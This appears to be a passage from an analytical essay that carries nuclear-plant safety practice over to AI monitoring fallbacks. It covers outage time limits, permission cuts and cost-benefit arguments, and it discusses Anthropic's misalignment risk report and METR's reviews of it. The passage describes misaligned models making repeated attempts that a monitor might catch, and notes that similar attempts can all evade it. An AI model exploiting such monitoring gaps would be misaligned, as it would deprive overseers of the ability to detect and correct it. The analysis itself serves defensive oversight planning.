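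Independence is the hardest requirement for an AI fallback to meet. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a post on an automation forum, explains that a layer must be unaffected by another layer's failure and by the conditions that caused it. A human reviewer may therefore count as independent when the monitor crashes, but not when a cloud outage takes down the monitor and also blocks the reviewer's alerts.

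Even a safeguard that passes usually gets limited credit. Analysts conventionally assume that a layer in the ordinary control system cuts risk by at most a factor of ten, so it fails on at least 10% of demands. According to Beedle, they also often assume that people make an error one time in ten, partly because under UK guidance a lower generic figure isn't acceptable without evidence from the site. The relief valve in the example gets a factor of 100, but it is a simple, correctly sized mechanical device.

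The limit may prevent the analyst from claiming a lower failure rate even when a calculation supports it. For example, Beedle calculates that the plant's pressure control would fail on only about 1% of demands if the plant used it every six weeks in normal operation, because staff would soon discover a fault.

In normal conditions, a sensible maximum to allow for an AI fallback is ten times the miss rate measured in tests. A company whose fallback missed 1% of cases in an easy test would still budget for 10%. The company would assume that the fallback catches nothing under stress until the fallback had been tested in those conditions. In the earlier example, that assumption raises the total from 37.3 to 57.3 harmful actions a year, which is about half too high. But allowing a factor of ten on every day, including days of stress, gives a total that is two thirds too low.

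### How long to run without a fallback

Nuclear plants have to plan for times when a backup isn't available. If an emergency generator breaks down, the plant can keep running for only a limited time. One plant's rules, on file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, allow seven days for the repair. Within the first 24 hours, the operators must also either rule out a common cause that could affect the other generator or test that generator.

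A proposed rule for the Millstone plant in Connecticut, also filed with the NRC, justifies allowing seven days on the grounds that the remaining power sources are adequate, repairs take a reasonable time, and a serious accident in that period is unlikely.

If both generators are out, the limit drops to two hours. Operators don't have to shut the reactor down at once because, according to another NRC document, an immediate shutdown could destabilise the grid, the plant's only other source of power. Under one set of rules held by the NRC, a plant that can't restore either generator within two hours has six more hours to reach hot standby and another 30 to reach cold shutdown. If it restores one, it has 72 hours from the start to restore the other.

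A plant can stay within a limit on the length of each outage and still have many outages. NRC's *Diesel Reliability* describes a proposal to let some repairs take longer than 72 hours but cap the total time per year that a plant could run with a generator out of service. The cap would depend on the reliability of the worst generator still in service.

An AI company can calculate how long its own fallback can be out of service. In the earlier example, losing the fallback on a normal day raises the expected number of harmful actions from 0.02 to 0.2, which adds one harmful action every five to six days. On the stress day, the expected number rises from 30 to 50, which adds one every 72 minutes. If the company will accept one extra harmful action per outage, those are its time limits. They resemble the nuclear limits only by chance, but in both cases the time allowed depends on what protection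 is left.

Unlike a reactor, an AI system can often give up its most dangerous abilities within seconds. The company can therefore cut the agents' permissions as soon as the fallback goes down, instead of letting them carry on as usual until the time runs out. The rules might look like this:

| What is down | Time limit | What agents may do until then |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback, on a normal day | Three days | Reversible work only |
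| The fallback, during an outage or attack | One hour | Read files and edit their own copies |
| The primary and the fallback | None | Read files only |

When the time runs out, the agents stop. An agent in the middle of a database migration may need to reach a safe stopping point first, for the same reason that a reactor gets time to shut down. In the first hour of any outage, an engineer should also check whether the fault could affect the primary, as the nuclear rule requires.

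None of these limits works if nobody notices that the fallback is down. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also covers Anthropic's disclosure of a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. In the example above, a fallback that was down unnoticed for eleven months would allow about 60 extra harmful actions, even without a stress day. A safer design makes agents' permissions expire automatically unless the fallback has recently passed a test, so they lapse even if nobody has noticed the fault.

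Organisations also tend to extend time limits when keeping to them becomes expensive. *Nuclear Leaks*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a critic of the NRC, describes how the regulator accepted a method for setting limits according to risk, with a maximum of 30 days. UCS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* says that a January 2017 approval concerning a generator at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona contradicted four other NRC decisions on virtually the same issue. An AI company under pressure to keep a product running will also be tempted to extend its limits, so it should decide in advance who can do so, and that person shouldn't be in charge of the product's revenue.

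### How much credit AI safeguards earn now

Chemical plant operators can take failure rates from published standards, but AI companies have no comparable source. The nearest substitute is for outsiders to review the companies' own arguments, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done with several of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It covers the models that existed on 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that, for each kind of misalignment, the report multiplies roughly how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. This is much like the multiplication above.

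Anthropic has only moderate confidence in its safeguards. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated". For hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, it considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" and relies more on such misalignment being very improbable.

Part of the case for "likely" is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them in places that Anthropic monitors, so the company would catch at least one and respond. A monitor with an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the ten attempts are so alike that the monitor catches all or none of them, its chance stays at 30%. Catching one attempt helps only if the company can still undo the damage from the others, and Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible threats.

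In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

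The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The review concerns catastrophes, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's monitor stops a coding agent from deleting a file. Still, the reviewers had seen more than the public, and they attributed little of the low risk to the safeguards. A company that claims similar safeguards reduce risk by a factor of ten should have its own evidence.

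METR had reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that models might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence indicated that the model wasn't capable enough. By November, METR still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

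Limited capability is unreliable protection because each new model may be more capable. Suppose the model in the example is capable enough to do serious damage with only 1% of its 37 harmful actions a year, which means about one serious incident every three years. If the next model raises the share to 20%, the company can expect more than seven a year with the same monitor and fallback. The company should therefore list limited capability separately from the safeguards in its budget and reassess it before each release.

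### The case against spending on fallbacks

Someone could accept these numbers and still prefer to spend the money on the primary. Halving the primary's miss rate in both conditions prevents 18.6 harmful actions a year, the same as halving the fallback's, and also halves the number of cases that reach the fallback. This fits Gabrielson's advice at AWS to improve the main mechanism instead of adding a second one.

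The argument is strongest when the primary can improve under stress, but most improvements are easier to make and measure on normal days. Even cutting the primary's normal miss rate from 2% to 0.5% would prevent only 5.5 of the 37 harmful actions. The cases the primary still misses may also be harder for the fallback to catch. If halving the primary's normal miss rate raises the fallback's miss rate from 10% to 15%, the number of harmful actions prevented on normal days falls from 3.6 to 1.8. A company should improve the primary first where that is cheap, then measure the fallback's miss rate again and recalculate.

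A more serious objection is that a fallback can give false comfort. In the example, there would be 122.8 harmful actions a year without a fallback, and the fallback reduces that number by a factor of 3.3. A manager who has seen only the 10% miss rate will think it reduces it by a factor of ten. If the company then gives its agents four times as much risky work, it ends up with 149 harmful actions a year, more than the 122.8 it would have had with no fallback and the original amount of work.

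If the agents' work stays as it was, the same fallback prevents 85 harmful actions a year, mostly on normal days. A company can keep most of that benefit by not expanding the agents' permissions on the basis of normal-day tests alone.

Strict rules can also waste money, which is the main warning in Beedle's paper. The standard assumption of 0.1 failures a year for each control loop would mean a dangerous failure every two or three weeks at a site with 200 loops, which he finds hard to reconcile with experience. Multiplying several cautious assumptions together can make a tiny gap look large. He estimates that once the frequency of a fatal accident is down to one in 100,000 a year, a plant can typically justify spending only about £4,000 more on reducing it further.

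The same test works for an AI fallback. If each harmful action costs $10,000, a fallback that prevents 85 a year is worth about $850,000 a year. If the system is a chatbot whose worst mistakes cost $100 each, the same fallback is worth about $8,500 a year, which won't pay for a human reviewer. A company running such a chatbot probably needs only a fixed rule that blocks the few worst answers, or a switch that turns the chatbot off.
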